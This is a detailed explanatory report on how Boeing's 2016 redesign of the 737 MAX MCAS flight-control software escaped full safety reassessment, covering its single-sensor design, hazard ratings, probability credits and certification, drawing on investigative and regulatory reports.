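# The Boeing 737 MAX and MCAS: how a consequential software change escaped full safety reassessment

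## The aircraft, the software function and the way airliners are certified

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle airliner, the fourth generation of the 737, which American regulators first approved in 1967. Its flight control computer runs a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which can push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. In March 2016, about a year before regulators approved the aircraft, Boeing increased the authority of MCAS, meaning how far and in what conditions it could act on its own. Boeing did not redo the full safety assessment, which documents how a system can fail, how often and with what effect, so the assessment covered an earlier version of MCAS than the one airlines flew. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS on two nearly new 737 MAX aircraft. Both crashed within minutes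 of takeoff, killing all 346 people on board.

### Larger engines on a low aircraft

The 737 sits close to the ground, which was convenient in the 1960s, when passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage into the hold by hand. The low fuselage became a constraint in 2011, when Airbus was developing a more fuel-efficient version of its competing A320. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it chose to put larger, more economical engines on its existing 737, the Next Generation (NG). *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, reports that the NG's engines cleared the ground by 17 inches, compared with 28 on Boeing's 787 and 29 on its 757. Larger engines would not fit in the same place, so Boeing mounted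 them further forward and higher up.

The 737 MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft behaved at a high angle of attack, the angle between the oncoming air and a reference line on the wing or aircraft. A wing produces more lift as this angle grows, until the airflow separates from the wing, lift drops and the aircraft stalls. At high angles, the casing around a large engine also produces some lift. Because the casing sits ahead of the aircraft's center of gravity, that lift pushes the nose up further.

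Pilots would have noticed this through the control column, the lever they pull back to raise the nose. Regulations require the column to resist the pull with a certain force, which makes it harder to drift into a stall by accident. According to the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020), the column of a MAX without MCAS would feel lighter than the rules allow in a few small regions of flight, such as the approach to a stall and tight turns at high g-force. Airliners do not normally fly there, but the rules still apply. In the wind-up turn, a high-speed test maneuver at a high angle of attack, pilots could feel the resistance slacken as they pulled. Boeing's engineers first considered correcting this with small metal vanes on the wings, but that did not prove satisfactory, so Boeing turned to software.

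The House committee's staff and the FAA disagree about what MCAS was for. The committee's staff say it was meant to lower the angle of attack, because engine thrust could pitch an already raised nose up further and risk a stall. The FAA says it corrected the feel of the control column, which was affected by the aerodynamic effects of the engines' size and position. The FAA's version seems better supported. After the crashes, the agency and Boeing tested the aircraft near the stall and found that its basic stall characteristics met the rules with or without MCAS, but that the column forces did not meet them without it. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), the report of an independent panel of safety and flight-test experts, adds that MCAS was also meant to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

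Boeing designed MCAS to move the largest control surface on the tail, although its purpose, adjusting the feel of the control column, sounds minor.

### How MCAS moved the tail

Two surfaces at the back of a 737 control its pitch. The elevator, a hinged flap, moves with the pilot's control column. Ahead of it is the stabilizer, a much larger horizontal surface that tilts as a whole and sets the aircraft's trim, the balance at which it holds its attitude without the pilot pushing or pulling. Pilots normally adjust the stabilizer with electric trim switches on the control wheel, which run a motor, but they can also turn a trim wheel by hand. If the motor malfunctions, they can disconnect it with cutout switches on the center stand between the two seats. This also disables MCAS, which works through the same motor.

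The 737 NG already had a Speed Trim System, which automatically moves the stabilizer during manual flight when the aircraft departs from the speed the pilots trimmed it for. Boeing built MCAS into that system as an additional control law, a rule the computer uses to turn sensor readings into commands.

MCAS could act only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted. Once the angle of attack passed a threshold that varied with airspeed, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second, by an amount that depended on the angle of attack and the speed. A small movement is enough at high speed because control surfaces are more effective in fast air. At low speed, the version that airlines flew could command up to 2.5 degrees, which took a little over nine seconds. As the stabilizer moved, a pilot pulling back on the column felt it grow heavier, as the rules require. When the aircraft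 returned to a low angle of attack, MCAS reversed its adjustment.

This design assumed a correct reading. If a faulty sensor kept reporting a high angle, the reading never returned to a low angle and MCAS repeated its command. Either pilot could stop the movement with the trim switches, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, and five seconds later the computer issued another nose-down command. Each command moved the stabilizer by a further increment, regardless of its current position. The FAA found that several commands could leave the stabilizer so far out of balance that the crew could no longer counter it with the elevator alone, so pulling back on the column would not be enough to raise the nose.

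The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes, one on each side of the forward fuselage, that line up with the airflow. MCAS as first certified used only one of them at a time. If a wire breaks, the unit that relays the reading detects the electrical fault and stops labeling the data as valid. But if a bird bends a vane or a workshop calibrates a sensor wrongly, the circuit stays intact and the wrong readings are still labeled valid. Comparing the two sensors would expose most errors of this kind, but the original MCAS did not do this.

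### Who applies and who approves

An airliner cannot enter service until the regulator has approved its design. In the United States, the FAA does this by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer applies for the certificate, makes the design decisions and has to show that the design complies with the regulations. The FAA then decides whether it does. The agency does some of this checking itself and authorizes some Boeing employees to make compliance findings on its behalf.

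For the MAX, Boeing applied for an amended certificate, which treats a design as a derivative of one the FAA has already approved rather than as a new aircraft. Under the Changed Product Rule, the applicant must assess whatever it has changed, and whatever the change affects, against the applicable standards, but need not reassess the rest. As a result, some of the requirements for the MAX dated from the original 1967 certification and some from the years between then and Boeing's application, while others took effect after Boeing had applied.

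The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), which presents the findings of a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, notes that the rule does not require an analysis of all interactions at the level of the whole aircraft. How much is assessed therefore depends heavily on how much the applicant judges a change to affect. The applicant makes that judgment at the start of a derivative program and again whenever the design changes during development.

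### What a safety assessment contains

The FAA's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes the usual course of a safety assessment, which begins with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers consider what would happen if each system's functions were lost or went wrong, given the phase of flight, the weather and what the crew would be facing at the time, and then rate how severe the effect would be. They do this early in a project, before the design details are settled, and under the guidance the applicant should update the assessment as necessary while the design develops.

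Engineers then work out how each of these failures could arise. They use failure mode and effects analysis to trace what happens when each part fails, and fault tree analysis to work back from an unwanted event to the combinations of faults that could produce it. They also look for common causes, such as a single sensor that supplies several systems. If safety depends on the crew acting, the applicant has to verify that the pilots will recognize the problem and can reasonably be expected to deal with it in time.

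The rating matters a great deal, because it determines both how rare the failure has to be and how deep the analysis goes. Leaving aside failures with no effect on safety, the FAA uses four hazard categories:

| Category | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 or less (10⁻³) |
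| Major | Significantly smaller margins or significantly more work; possibly injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less (10⁻⁵) |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too burdened to be relied on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less (10⁻⁷) |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in 1 billion or less (10⁻⁹) |

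The probability is an average, calculated by dividing the number of times engineers expect the failure to occur on all aircraft of the type, over the fleet's life, by the total hours those aircraft will fly. For minor failures, the figure is only a reference, and the applicant does not have to prove it. For other failures, the numbers support engineering judgment but do not replace it. Under the guidance, meeting them is some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough.

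Each step up in category, from major to hazardous to catastrophic, requires a failure to be a hundred times rarer. By late 2020 the 737 NG fleet had flown more than 190 million hours, according to the FAA's advisory board. Over that many hours, a failure at the limit for the major category would occur about 1,900 times, one at the hazardous limit about 19 times, and one at the catastrophic limit probably not at all (the expected number is 0.19).

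These figures come from the 2024 guidance. While Boeing was developing the MAX, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) was in force instead. Its summary of safe design mentions only major and catastrophic failures, but manufacturers had long since adopted a hazardous category between the two, and Boeing used it on the MAX.

### The single-failure principle

The requirement for catastrophic failures limits their probability and also forbids any single failure from causing one. The applicant has to assume that any one component or connection will fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and show that the aircraft survives. The guidance makes an exception for failures that any knowledgeable person would agree will not happen, but the applicant cannot use probabilities to argue for that exception. A vane clearly does not qualify, because it sticks out of the fuselage, where birds and ground equipment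 can hit it. The principle predates 2024, as the FAA's 1988 text already stated that single failures should not prevent continued safe flight and landing.

A false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor is a single failure. Boeing could therefore use one sensor for MCAS only if the resulting nose-down command was not rated catastrophic. The hazard rating depended on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer and on an assumption that pilots would respond correctly and within seconds.

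The FAA's guidance lists several techniques for making a design tolerate failures, including redundancy (having more than one independent means of doing the same thing), isolating systems from one another, warning the crew, giving the crew a procedure, and limiting how much damage a failure can do. Both the 1988 and 2024 editions caution that one technique alone is seldom adequate. The original MCAS had no redundancy against a bad sensor. Its main protections were the crew and the cap on how far a single command could move the stabilizer. The cap was therefore a safety feature, and raising it weakened one of the few protections MCAS had. Raising such a cap is a reason to reopen the hazard rating, even if the sensors, motor and switches stay the same.

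### The main dates

The dates below come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, apart from the application date, which the Joint Authorities Technical Review gives.

- **30 June 2012:** Boeing applies for certification of the 737-8, the first MAX model.
- **30 March 2016:** The senior leaders of the MAX program approve the redesign of MCAS.
- **8 March 2017:** The FAA certifies the 737-8.
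- **May 2017:** Malindo Air of Malaysia begins the first passenger service.
- **29 October 2018:** Lion Air flight 610 crashes into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board.
- **10 March 2019:** Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board.
- **13 March 2019:** The FAA grounds the aircraft.

The program's leaders approved the redesign about four-fifths of the way from application to certification, with a little over eleven months left. According to the Indonesian accident investigators, quoted by the trade site AirInsight, the redesign extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit on its command to 2.5 degrees.

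The same investigators blamed the Lion Air crash on the airline's maintenance, its pilots and a Florida firm that had supplied a component, as well as on the software, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). They concluded that the design and certification of MCAS had not adequately considered how likely a loss of control was.

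## The 2016 redesign that gave MCAS more authority

Boeing first designed MCAS for a single maneuver, the wind-up turn at high speed, and in March 2016 extended it to stalls at low speed. Its engineers recorded the requirements, their assumptions and their hazard findings in an internal document called a coordination sheet, which they had revised seven times by June 2018. Revision D dates from 30 March 2016, the day the program's leaders approved the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the record of a hearing with Boeing's chief executive, reprints that revision with the old wording struck through, so readers can compare much of the two designs line by line.

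### From fast turns to slow stalls

The original MCAS acted only if the angle of attack was high and the load factor exceeded 1.3 g. The load factor is the ratio of the wings' lift to the aircraft's weight. It is 1 g in straight and level flight and rises as a turn tightens. In a level turn it equals 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle, so 1.3 g corresponds to a bank of about 40 degrees. Airliners seldom bank beyond 30 degrees, which gives about 1.15 g, so the original MCAS would hardly ever have acted with passengers on board.

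According to AVweb's *Boeing Made MAX MCAS More Aggressive In Late Development*, accelerometers supplied the load factor and the vanes supplied the angle of attack. A bent or miscalibrated vane could not trigger this version by itself in ordinary flight, because the load factor also had to exceed 1.3 g, as it might in a steep turn or strong turbulence.

The first MAX flew in January 2016, and test pilots found that it handled badly near a low-speed stall. Certification rules require that an aircraft clearly indicate to the pilot that it has stalled, that its nose not pitch up abnormally, and that the pilot have to keep pulling on the column all the way into the stall. Boeing's engineers concluded in Revision D that they should change MCAS to improve handling in low-speed stalls with the flaps retracted, and adjust its settings for high-speed maneuvers.

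MCAS could not perform its new task while it required a load factor of 1.3 g. In a basic low-speed stall test, the pilot slows the aircraft gradually with the wings level, and the load factor stays close to 1 g. The engineers removed the condition and specified that MCAS should operate at all load factors. They did not replace it with another independent check, so with the autopilot off and the flaps up, a high reading from one angle-of-attack vane was now enough to activate MCAS.

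The table gives speeds as Mach numbers, which are fractions of the speed of sound.

| | Original version | Version approved in March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Column feel in high-speed turns | The same, plus stall behavior at low speed |
| Speed range | About Mach 0.68 to 0.82 | Mach 0.20 to 0.84 |
| Trigger | High angle of attack and more than 1.3 g | High angle of attack at any load factor |
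| Largest movement per command | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees at low speed, falling to 0.65 at high speed |
| Rate of movement | 0.27 degrees per second | 0.27 degrees per second |
| Time to reach the limit | 2.2 seconds | 9.3 seconds at low speed, 2.4 at high speed |
| Could act again after the pilot trimmed | Probably | Yes |

The engineers chose 0.27 degrees per second because pilots in a simulator found it adequate and the autopilot already moved the stabilizer at that rate with the flaps down. AVweb gives a much slower rate for the original version, 0.6 degrees in ten seconds, but Boeing's figure is more reliable, and Revision D contains no sign of an earlier, slower rate.

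The redesign extended MCAS to low speeds, at which every flight begins and ends. The original version did not act there at all, but the new one had a limit of 2.5 degrees. The limit at high speed barely changed. The increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees given in most accounts therefore compares the original high-speed limit with the new low-speed limit. The chair of the Joint Authorities Technical Review wrote that MCAS had gone from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive", and asked whether anyone had thought through the consequences of designing software for one scenario and then modifying it for another.

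### How far the stabilizer moved before a pilot acted

Boeing assumed, with little evidence, that pilots would respond to a false activation in about four seconds. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabilizer would move 1.08 degrees in that time unless stopped. The original limit would have stopped it at 0.6 degrees, almost two seconds before Boeing expected the pilot to respond. The new limit of 2.5 degrees let it move another 1.42 degrees after the four seconds had passed. If a pilot took ten seconds to respond, MCAS would already have applied the full 2.5 degrees.

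Under the original MCAS, a single false command produced the same stabilizer displacement whether the pilot reacted in four seconds or ten. After the redesign, a pilot who took ten seconds faced more than twice as much displacement as one who took four.

The 737's stabilizer can travel from 4.2 degrees nose-down to 12.9 degrees nose-up, according to Satcom Guru's *Stabilizer Trim* (2018), a post on an engineering blog. The original limit on an MCAS command was a seventh of the nose-down part of that range, and the new one was about three-fifths. Two full commands add up to 5 degrees, more than the whole nose-down part, though how close they would bring the stabilizer to its stop depends on where it starts.

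On earlier Boeing aircraft, pilots could stop a stabilizer from running away nose-down by pulling back on the control column. MCAS also bypassed this protection, known as the column cutout. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) traces it back to the 707, some 60 years earlier. Boeing relied on the cutout when it assumed that a runaway would leave the stabilizer no more than 0.6 units out of trim (a unit is about one degree). Boeing's December 2018 slides for the FAA confirm that the cutout stopped the older Speed Trim System but not MCAS.

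Boeing had MCAS bypass the cutout because MCAS had to move the stabilizer nose-down while the pilot was pulling back, which the cutout prevents. One false command could have moved the stabilizer at most about 0.6 units under the original limit, but up to four times that under the new one.

### Why the larger number could look harmless

The force on a control surface grows with the square of the airspeed. In simplified form:

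F = k × δ × V²

Here δ is the angle through which the surface moves, V is the airspeed, and k combines factors such as the size of the surface and the density of the air. At half the speed, V² falls to a quarter, so the surface has to move four times as far to produce the same force. Four times 0.6 degrees is 2.4 degrees, very close to the new limit. An engineer thinking about force rather than angle could have concluded that the redesigned MCAS produced about as much force as the original, but at a lower speed.

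This is an illustration, and Boeing's engineers gave a different reason in the coordination sheet. They wrote that they had worked out how much stabilizer movement it took "to prevent pilot push forces". If the nose rises by itself near a stall, the pilot has to push the column to hold it down, which the rules do not allow. Boeing therefore based the limit on what MCAS needed to do when it was working properly. The square law helps explain why that took a larger angle at low speed, but Boeing cannot simply have scaled the limit by it. The square of the speed falls by a factor of almost 18 between Mach 0.84 and Mach 0.20, which would have raised the limit from 0.65 degrees to more than 11, but Boeing set it at 2.5 degrees.

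The illustration fits better with how the engineers thought about failures. In a simulator, they tested a false 3-degree nose-down command at low speed and rated it minor. They considered recovery at high Mach numbers the critical case, and Boeing kept the earlier version of the safety assessment.

The comparison assumes constant speed, but an aircraft accelerates in a dive, and the stabilizer stays where MCAS put it. The force from a given stabilizer displacement grows with the square of speed, so a 50% increase in speed makes it 2.25 times as large. The elevator's force also grows with speed, which offsets some of this. But the control column becomes harder to pull, so the pilot may not be strong enough to use the elevator fully. MCAS would not move the stabilizer back as long as a faulty vane kept giving a high angle-of-attack reading.

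MCAS set its limit by Mach number, but the stabilizer's force at a given Mach number also rises with air pressure, which is about four times as high at sea level as at 35,000 feet. By the same rough formula, a degree of stabilizer at Mach 0.42 near sea level produces about as much force as a degree at Mach 0.84 at cruising altitude. If MCAS could still command anything near 2.5 degrees at Mach 0.42, a false command soon after takeoff, at the low altitudes of both accident flights, would have been far stronger than one in cruise.

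Boeing's engineers noted in the same sheet that a slow reaction to a stabilizer runaway had proved catastrophic in the simulator, because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from overspeeding. They also listed as a requirement that MCAS must not interfere with recovery from a dive. Boeing had assumed that crews would trim out the MCAS commands. At the October 2019 hearing, John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, conceded that when the crews did not do so, MCAS put the aircraft into a dive from which they could not recover.

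### The meeting of 30 March 2016

The engineers presented the redesign to the program's leaders at Boeing's campus in Everett, Washington. Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, who obtained the slides, give the title as "737 MAX / Stall Characteristics – Mitigation". Keith Leverkuhn, the vice president who ran the MAX program, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved the redesign.

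Two days later, a manager in the aerodynamics group emailed that the meeting had approved a configuration to deal with the aircraft's basic stall characteristics and an MCAS update for "a special case of high altitude, flaps up stall characteristics". That description is much narrower than the one the engineers wrote in Revision D. Someone who knew of the change only from the email would have had no reason to suspect that MCAS could now act from Mach 0.20 upward, that it no longer had a g-force condition, or that its largest movement had quadrupled.

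The slides did include a plan for communicating with the FAA. Boeing and FAA pilots would try the new software in a simulator around 13 June and in the air around 11 July. This is evidence that the people at the meeting did not mean to hide the redesign. But the flights were planned to test maneuver procedures and stall characteristics. Such tests mostly show how an aircraft handles when its sensors work, and would not necessarily show what MCAS did with a false reading. A few hours after the meeting, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

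In a May 2020 interview with the committee's staff, Teal confirmed that when he approved MCAS he had not known that it relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that Boeing had evidence that a pilot who took ten seconds to respond could lose the aircraft. He said he was responsible for the aircraft's requirements, design, testing and certification, but no engineers reported directly to him; they reported to the heads of their disciplines. He maintained that Boeing had followed its process and that the MAX was safe as designed.

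Teal needed these facts to judge whether raising the limit mattered, even though a chief project engineer can't reasonably be expected to know every detail of an airliner. The single sensor affected how likely a false command was, repetition affected how far the stabilizer could move, and the ten-second result showed what could happen if the crew responded slowly. Without this information, Teal could assess the redesign as a remedy for poor stall handling but not as a new hazard. His approval gave the decision a senior engineer's backing but probably added little scrutiny.

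### Repeated commands

Revision D includes the rule that let MCAS resume after a pilot had trimmed. None of the struck-out text suggests that this rule was new in 2016, so the original MCAS could probably activate repeatedly too. But the original moved the stabilizer at most 0.6 degrees at a time and would have needed five commands to pass 2.5 degrees. It also had the g-force condition, which would normally have kept a false reading from starting the sequence.

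Under the new limit, two MCAS activations could move the stabilizer about 5 degrees in roughly 24 seconds. If a pilot only tapped the trim switch after the first full command, MCAS waited five seconds and commanded another 2.5 degrees. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the column was too heavy to move after two activations that were not countered. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about the last six minutes of the Lion Air flight, and four times on the Ethiopian flight.

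Boeing encountered the repetition less than three months after the approval. On 13 June 2016 a test pilot flying a low-speed maneuver found MCAS working against his attempts to trim. An engineer who read the flight data called the behavior "ratchiness" and recommended logging it as a problem to resolve. Two days later, another engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but that could be true only of faults the electronics detected, which did not include a bent vane. On 20 June the matter was described in a further reply as not a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim".

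Participants in a review meeting on 22 June decided to raise the angle of attack at which MCAS triggered so that it would not activate in that maneuver, a change described in the minutes as an "easy fix". They concluded that other systems would also react to false readings and that MCAS was "small in comparison". They saw no need for a redesign or more flight tests. Boeing later told the committee that its technical experts and pilots had judged that crews could manage repeated activation with well-understood techniques.

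The fix dealt with the complaint from the test flight, where the sensor had presumably been working. It did little about a faulty sensor, because a large enough error would also pass the higher threshold. Describing MCAS as small was reasonable when it was limited to 0.6 degrees, but by June 2016 it could command four times that, and could do so more than once.

### The tanker's earlier MCAS

Before it developed MCAS for the MAX, Boeing had built a more cautious version for the KC-46, an Air Force refueling tanker based on the 767 airliner. In March 2019 the Air Force told Air Force Magazine that the tanker's MCAS compares the readings of two sensors and disengages if the pilot moves the stick. Quartz's *Boeing's 737 Max MCAS has better designed military forerunner* quotes an Air Force procurement chief as saying that "when the pilot grabs the stick, the pilot is completely in control". The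 tanker's MCAS also moves the stabilizer only once per activation, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. CNN (2019) reports that Boeing limited how hard the system could push the nose down, so that the pilot would not lose control.

Boeing said the two systems are not directly comparable, according to aeroTELEGRAPH's *Before Boeing 737 Max*. The tanker has a more advanced flight-control computer system. The two functions also serve somewhat different purposes. The Air Force said the tanker needs MCAS because its weight and balance shift as it moves and offloads fuel, whereas on the MAX Boeing wanted the column to feel heavier while the pilot pulled it. A MAX version that disengaged whenever the pilot pulled back could hardly have done that. A much lower limit would also have been difficult, because Boeing had based the 2.5 degrees on what low-speed stalls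 required.

Boeing's objection is much weaker for the remaining two measures, comparing two sensors and restricting MCAS to one activation, because neither would have stopped MCAS from making its full movement in a real stall. The MAX already had two vanes, and CNN reports that by September 2019 Boeing was preparing software that would use both.

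## How the hazard was rated and why the rating was not reopened

Boeing rated the loss of MCAS as a minor failure. It rated an uncommanded activation, in which MCAS pushes the nose down without cause, as major in the normal flight envelope and hazardous in the operational flight envelope. The normal envelope is the range of speeds, loads and attitudes in which airliners routinely fly. The operational envelope also includes conditions they meet only occasionally, such as the wind-up turn for which Boeing first designed MCAS.

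KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the Lion Air crash, gives both ratings for an uncommanded activation. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a set of recommendations from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), confirms the major rating from Boeing's analysis of the stabilizer. The Joint Authorities Technical Review confirms the hazardous rating and found the requirement for loss of MCAS in Boeing's internal safety documents.

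| How MCAS fails | Flight envelope | Boeing's rating | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stops working | Not distinguished | Minor | 1 in 1,000 |
| It moves the stabilizer without cause | Normal | Major | 1 in 100,000 |
| It moves the stabilizer without cause | Operational | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |

The minor rating for a loss of MCAS looks sound. During certification, pilots flew wind-up turns to 1.6 g without the Speed Trim System, which contains MCAS, and Boeing later flew them to about 2 g without finding unsafe behavior. Boeing needed MCAS to meet the handling rules, however, and the international panel could not tell whether it was reliable enough for that purpose, because a minor rating requires no numerical analysis. Neither crash was caused by a loss of MCAS, so the ratings that mattered were those for a false activation.

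### What pilots tested in the simulator

Boeing first rated the hazard in late 2012, using pilots in a full-motion engineering simulator. According to KNKT, it assessed two false commands. In one, MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.6 degrees, its limit at the time. The other was equivalent to three seconds of unwanted movement, or 0.81 degrees at MCAS's rate. The pilots faced these failures in a wind-up turn and in level flight, and Boeing rated both failures as major.

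In 2012, the three-second case moved the stabilizer farther than any single MCAS command could. After the redesign, a full command at low speed could move it 2.5 degrees, three times as far as in the three-second case.

Boeing's engineers created the failures by moving the simulated stabilizer directly, as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and noticed the nose drop. But a false angle-of-attack reading can also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and make the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's. The NTSB found that all of this happened on both accident flights and on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which landed safely.

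Boeing told investigators that it had wanted to know how pilots would respond to the stabilizer's movement, whatever the cause. That is a reasonable way to rate a movement with many possible causes, but the hazard rating also depends on the crew's workload, which includes everything else the fault does at the same time. Satcom Guru argues that disagreeing instruments and a false stall warning, each major by itself, probably add up to a hazardous failure before MCAS moves the stabilizer. This is one engineer's judgment, not a test result, but it fits the FAA's definition of hazardous.

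### What a major rating allowed

Because Boeing rated uncommanded MCAS activation as major in normal flight, it did not carry out a fault tree analysis for that hazard. KNKT explains that Boeing had to do fault tree analysis and failure mode and effects analysis only for hazardous and catastrophic failures. A failure mode and effects analysis would have covered the angle-of-attack vane, and should have shown that one wrong reading was enough to activate MCAS.

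The reasoning was circular because the rating exempted Boeing from the analysis most likely to show that the rating was too low. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the board asked Boeing for the fault trees when it examined the corrected MCAS after the crashes, and closed the request only once it had an integrated safety assessment dated 25 August 2020.

The rating also determined whether a single vane was reliable enough. Satcom Guru puts the vane's declared failure rate at 1 in 100,000 flight hours and its actual rate at about 1 in 10 million. KNKT's figures support the lower rate. 737s had 25 stick-shaker activations in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, or about one per 10 million hours, and angle-of-attack failures caused most of them. The table compares both rates with the limit for each rating.

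| If a false activation in normal flight is | Limit per flight hour | Vane at its declared rate | Vane at its rate in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | Just meets the limit | Meets it a hundredfold |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 100 times too frequent | About at the limit |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 10,000 times too frequent | 100 times too frequent |

A major rating let Boeing use one angle-of-attack vane without further justification. A hazardous rating would have required a second vane, given the declared failure rate, though Boeing might have tried to argue from the service record that one was enough. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out a single vane under the single-failure principle, regardless of its record.

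KNKT calculates a higher failure rate for the vane. It estimates that the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours by the time of the Lion Air crash, with two vanes on each aircraft, and counts one failure. That is one failure per million vane-hours, ten times the hazardous limit. But one failure is weak evidence for a rate, and the 17-year record is probably the better guide to how often vanes fail. The effect of a failure had changed on the MAX. The 25 earlier events gave crews a false stall warning, but the older 737s had no MCAS to act on the same reading.

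### The probability credit

Boeing did have one hazardous rating, for the operational envelope, and that rating should have imposed a limit of 1 in 10 million. Boeing met the limit without making MCAS that reliable. Its safety assessment took credit for how seldom an aircraft is in that part of the envelope, which it put at 1 in 1,000, and multiplied:

1/1,000 (aircraft in the operational envelope) × 1/10,000 (MCAS fails) = 1/10,000,000

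The credit allowed MCAS itself to fail as often as once in 10,000 hours. The major rating for normal flight already set a limit ten times stricter, once in 100,000 hours, so the hazardous rating added no further requirement to the design.

The blog Satcom Guru points out that without the credit for limited exposure, the vane's declared failure rate would have been a hundred times too high, and Boeing would have had to compare two sensors or find some other protection. A comparison added for steep turns would also have worked just after takeoff. The blog also objects that Boeing was accepting more frequent malfunctions where their effect was worse. That objection is a little unfair, because analysts often allow for how long a system is exposed to a risk, and the same MCAS had to meet the stricter figure anyway.

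The Joint Authorities Technical Review criticized Boeing for taking the number from the FAA's flight test guide, which gives probabilities for different parts of the flight envelope. In the panel's view, those probabilities are meant to help choose which cases to fly when testing an aircraft's handling, not to support the numerical part of a system safety assessment. The panel noted that using them in such an assessment was not standard industry practice.

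There is also a mathematical problem. Multiplying the two probabilities is correct only if the events are independent. The general rule is:

P(F and E) = P(F) × P(E | F)

Here F is a false MCAS command, E is the aircraft being in the operational envelope, and P(E | F) is the probability of E given F. Boeing set P(E | F) to 1 in 1,000, which is the probability of E for an aircraft with no faults.

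This was defensible for the original MCAS with a bent vane, because the g-force condition required the aircraft to be already maneuvering hard for an unrelated reason. After the redesign removed that condition, a false reading could start MCAS in ordinary flight, and the command could by itself take the aircraft out of the normal envelope as the nose dropped and the speed rose.

If one false command in ten leads to the hazardous event, P(E | F) is 1 in 10, not 1 in 1,000. An MCAS that fails once in 10,000 hours then produces the event once in 100,000 hours, which is a hundred times the limit. One in ten is only an illustration, but the credit fails for any value much above 1 in 1,000, and Boeing had no evidence that the true value was that low when a false reading triggered the command.

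The credit does not explain the accidents by itself, because Boeing did not apply it to normal flight, where the company relied on the rating of major. A correct treatment of the operational envelope would have indirectly exposed the reliance on a single vane, but the more direct failure was that Boeing did not revisit the major rating after making MCAS more powerful.

### From Revision C to Revision E

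Boeing's last documented failure analysis of MCAS covered Revision C of the software's requirements. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of later revisions. In Revision C, the lookup table from which the software read its stabilizer commands contained only high-speed values. Boeing added the low-speed values in Revision D, during the flight tests, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E.

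One reason Boeing's engineers gave for treating MCAS lightly was that it was not "new or novel", since the Air Force tanker already had it. This argument suited Revision C better than Revision D, because Revision C, like the tanker, had only high-speed values. The panel thought the MAX version differed enough from the tanker's, in what it did and how, that Boeing should have presented it as novel from the start.

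### What Boeing did reassess in 2016

Accounts differ on whether Boeing tested MCAS's full low-speed command in the simulator, and KNKT contradicts itself. In its description of the certification, KNKT reports that Boeing evaluated a full nose-down command at low speed in the simulator and rated it minor. In its analysis, KNKT says that Boeing simulated only the high-speed limit of 0.6 degrees and never the low-speed limit of 2.5 degrees. The NTSB states that pilots re-evaluated the hazards in the motion simulator after the March 2016 change and did not change the classification.

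KNKT's first version is more likely to be right. It agrees with the NTSB and with Revision D, in which the engineers recorded a simulator test of a 3-degree command at low speed. Boeing did not test the case where a false vane reading makes MCAS drive the stabilizer to its limit while the stick shaker is active and the instruments disagree. KNKT may have had this in mind, since it then complains that nobody evaluated the combined effects in the cockpit.

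Boeing seems to have reassessed the change with a simulator test at low speed and engineering arguments for the rest. Its engineers ran no new piloted test of the three-second failure at low speed, because three seconds of movement would not reach the new limit and so had to be less severe than a full command. They relied on the old tests for high speed, reasoning that the aircraft's shape and the high-speed limit had changed little. They recorded the outcome in the coordination sheet but not in the stabilizer's safety assessment.

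One flight demonstration also did not reflect the expanded MCAS. The rules require an aircraft to remain controllable after three seconds of unwanted trim, and Boeing showed this with the stabilizer 0.6 units nose-down, a figure it had calculated from the ordinary electric trim rate of 0.2 degrees per second. The Joint Authorities Technical Review pointed out that MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, and that a failure could move it at the same rate. Three seconds at that rate would move the stabilizer 0.81 degrees, and a full low-speed MCAS command would move it more than four times as far as Boeing had demonstrated.

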